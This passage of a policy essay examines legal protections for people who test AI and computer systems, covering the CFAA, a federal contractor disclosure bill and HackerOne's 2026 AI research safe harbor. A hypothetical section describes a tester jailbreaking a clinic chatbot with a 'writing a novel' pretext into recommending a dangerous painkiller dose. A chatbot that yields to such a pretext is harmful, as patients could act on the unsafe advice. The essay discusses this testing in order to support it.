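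In April 2023 HackerOne helped found the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for laws that favour this kind of research. The other founders included Google, Intel and two of HackerOne's competitors, Bugcrowd and Intigriti. The council also approached the UK government about the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's counterpart to the CFAA. That act makes unauthorised access an offence whatever the motive and has no specific defence for researchers. A defence written into the act would be stronger than the American policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court and a minister could not withdraw it by memo.

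### Federal contractors

Cohen's most specific request to Congress concerns federal contractors. Civilian agencies have had to run VDPs since 2020, but their contractors don't have to, according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Lankford Introduce Legislation to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity Measures* (2025). A researcher who finds a flaw in a system run by a contractor may therefore have nowhere to report it and no rules to follow.

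The *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would change that. It would cover contracts above a standard purchasing threshold, which has been $350,000 since October 2025, and any contractor that uses or runs a federal information system on an agency's behalf. OMB, where Cohen was once general counsel, would have 180 days to recommend contract language. The council that writes federal purchasing rules would then have 180 days to act, so the duty might not start until about a year after the bill became law. An agency could waive it for national security or research but would have to justify the waiver to Congress within 30 days.

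Cohen argued in Warner's announcement that the bill would bring contractors into line with "the agencies they serve". This argument is more persuasive than the one from the OPM breach, in which the intruder used a working login. Personal records are just as sensitive on a contractor's server as on an agency's. The bill would burden small contractors most, since they would have to sort useful reports from worthless ones, perhaps without any security staff. It makes no exception for them beyond the threshold.

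An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Bill requiring federal contractors to have vulnerability disclosure policies gets House redo*. The House passed the new version on 3 March 2025, and Senators Mark Warner and James Lankford introduced a Senate version that May. Both went to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Senate bill was still there in September 2026, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, and there has been no sign of movement since. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless the Senate acts first or someone adds the text to another bill.

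### The letter on AI testing

On 16 April 2024 Cohen wrote to three senior Justice Department officials about a gap in the 2022 policy, which protected people looking for security flaws but not people testing AI systems for bias, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation. In HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), Cohen asked the department to protect this work too when done in good faith. Cohen also wanted government, companies and civil society to agree on how independent AI testing should work, and asked for a way to share information about AI flaws, modelled on existing arrangements for cyber threats.

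The department was already sympathetic. A day earlier one of the three officials, John Lynch, had written to the Copyright Office in support of a related request. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, and HackerOne wanted an exemption for people who test generative AI for bias. That October the Librarian of Congress declined to grant it, but the ruling indicated that some common ways of testing AI do not break section 1201. In *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen credited HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council with a ruling that lowered the legal risk.

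Another of the officials, Nicole Argentieri, said in 2024 that AI red-teaming, deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, would be "essential" to the integrity and safety of AI systems. She also announced that the department was revising its vulnerability disclosure framework to cover AI, a change HackerOne (2024) welcomed. But the framework advises organisations on designing a VDP, so revising it could help companies write better rules without changing whom prosecutors may charge.

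Eighteen months after the letter, Cohen repeated the request in HackerOne's comments to the White House science office, *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cohen wrote that nobody had yet extended the protections to broader AI research, and urged the office to lead a government-wide effort to do so. Cohen now described the tests as looking for "unintended outcomes, toxic content, and other non-security harms", and mentioned bias only when recalling the copyright request. Cohen may have chosen terms more likely to appeal to the Trump administration.

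### The AI safe harbor of January 2026

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can make to people who test their AI systems. In *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Johnson (2026) reported Cohen's view that, without more guidance from the Justice Department, industry had to do the groundwork itself. Her model for this was the years of advocacy before the 2022 policy.

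HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers a wider range of research than the company's older promise to security testers. The older promise applies to someone who accesses a computer "solely" to deal with a security flaw or vulnerability. The AI statement drops "solely" and covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in an AI system.

A company that adopts it declares such research authorised, which makes a CFAA case much harder to bring. The company also waives any terms of service that would restrict the research. It agrees not to sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections, which addresses the problem under section 1201.

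If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, as long as the researcher asks and the company has the information. In its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026) called this "supporting researchers", which sounds like a bigger commitment than it is, since the company does not have to pay for a lawyer.

In return, the researcher must report the work to the company while its program is active, avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. Researchers risk losing protection if they hold back findings until someone pays, do unnecessary damage, take sensitive data, or copy the system to build a competing product. The last is a worry for AI companies, whose rivals can train models on their products' answers. Anyone unsure whether a test is acceptable should ask first.

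HackerOne's guidance adds that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. This improves on the rules that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found at Meta and Anthropic, which gave the companies "final and sole discretion" over the question of good faith. But the statement that companies adopt is separate from the guidance and includes neither point, so a researcher might have trouble holding a company to them.

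HackerOne's customers can turn on the safe harbor in their settings, but only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. New programs have the security version on by default, but not the AI version. Adopting the AI version puts a badge on the company's page but doesn't change which systems are open to testing, so a researcher still has to check that the company's chatbot is listed.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted it. HackerOne named none at the launch and does not appear to have published a list since. HackerOne's help page about it names General Motors, John Deere, the UK Ministry of Defence and the US Postal Service, but as examples of organisations that offer safe harbor in general.

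### Testing a chatbot

Suppose the dental clinic whose booking page Sam tested now has a VDP with the older, security-only safe harbor. It has also added a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need to be seen. Sam sends it 200 messages about the same toothache, changing only the patient's name and how fluent the English is. The chatbot offers most of the fluent writers a same-day appointment and tells many of the others to take painkillers and wait. Sam then claims to be writing a novel and gets the chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose of painkillers.

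Sam has not guessed a password or seen anyone's records. The trick with the novel might count as a security flaw, since it got past the chatbot's safeguards, but the unequal advice almost certainly would not. The clinic's promise therefore may not cover the test for unequal advice, and if the clinic's terms of use forbid automated or misleading messages, it could accuse Sam of breaking them. The Justice Department's policy has the same gap.

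AI companies' rules have often been just as narrow. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that most companies' protections covered traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account, but not wider safety research. OpenAI was an exception because it had added "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Johnson noted in January 2026 that Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, defined good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability.

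Even so, Sam is unlikely to be arrested. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the CFAA merely by misusing information they are allowed to access. Under the 2022 policy, prosecutors are also not supposed to bring charges just because someone broke a website's terms of use. Sam is much more likely to face a blocked account or a threatening letter from a lawyer, but that may be enough to stop an unpaid tester. Sam's legal position also gets worse if the clinic blocks Sam and Sam comes back under another name.

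The AI safe harbor would help Sam, because unequal medical advice is an unintended outcome and the clinic would have lifted the terms that Sam broke. But it would not bind the company that supplied the underlying AI model, and that company could still ban Sam. The findings must also serve the safety or security of the system or "those who use" it. That wording fits bias against the clinic's patients, who use its system, better than bias against job applicants whom an employer's AI system rejects, because the employer is the one using that system.

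### Cohen's wider views on regulation

In the interview with The Regulatory Review, from shortly before February 2026, Cohen said that regulations can take years to write and may be irrelevant by the time they are finished. Cohen preferred rules that encourage lasting habits, especially finding and fixing flaws and monitoring systems continuously. Cohen had concluded from the OPM breach that everyone in a supply chain should meet the same baseline standards, and expected that lesson to apply to AI too.

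Cohen thinks regulators should consult technology companies because they often learn about new attacks and technical advances before the government does. They do, but they also have the most to gain from weak rules. Asked about the benefits and drawbacks of the Trump administration's deregulatory plan for AI, Cohen praised its provisions for sharing information about AI flaws and holding "hackathons" to test AI systems, but did not name a drawback. Cohen argued that companies will have to earn trust whatever the regulations require. It is hard to see why the need to earn trust would be enough pressure for AI developers but not for federal contractors.

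Some states have since set their own standards. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Their requirements for large developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, are much narrower than a baseline for every AI system. None has a safe harbor for security researchers who use these models in their work. Connecticut's comes closest because it defines a cyberattack as something done without authorisation.

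Cohen also urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. She argued that companies, like researchers, may keep quiet if they are unsure whether the law protects them.

Congress has renewed the law for short periods at a time. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Senator Rand Paul says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law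 stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul chairs the committee that also has the contractor bill, so two of Cohen's requests to Congress depend partly on him.

### HackerOne's commercial interest

HackerOne sells much of what Cohen recommends. In the interview, Cohen said government and business should adopt AI red-teaming, bug bounties and continuous monitoring. In its comments to the White House science office, the company lists bug bounties and AI red-teaming among its products. A rule that required thousands of contractors to open VDPs would create many potential customers for HackerOne. The AI safe harbor is a feature of HackerOne's platform.

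This is a good reason to check Cohen's claims, but not to dismiss them all. Others with nothing to sell, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and Justice Department officials, also support legal protection for AI testers, which would help even researchers who never use HackerOne. The contractor bill does not require anyone to pay for reports, and a small company could comply by publishing a policy, providing an email address and having someone deal with the messages. Cohen's interest matters more when they recommend bug bounties or continuous testing, because HackerOne is a poor judge of whether the service is worth its price.

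### What a voluntary promise can do

The AI safe harbor binds only the companies that adopt it. A company that dislikes outside scrutiny is more likely to threaten a researcher and less likely to adopt it, so researchers may lack protection where they most need it. Earlier promises are not encouraging. In July 2023, leading AI companies told the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few had done so and called on Congress to create a safe harbor in law.

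Cohen's best reply is that voluntary practice can come first and change what governments will accept. The Pentagon and many companies invited hackers to test their systems for years before the Justice Department adopted its 2022 policy. A promise also has some legal force from the start, because it authorises the research.

Cohen evidently does not think the safe harbor is enough. Less than three months before HackerOne launched it, Cohen asked the White House science office for clear legal protections. But Cohen has asked the Justice Department for a change in charging policy. A policy change would be quicker to get than a new law and would cover AI systems whose owners have promised nothing, though it would have the same limits as the 2022 policy.
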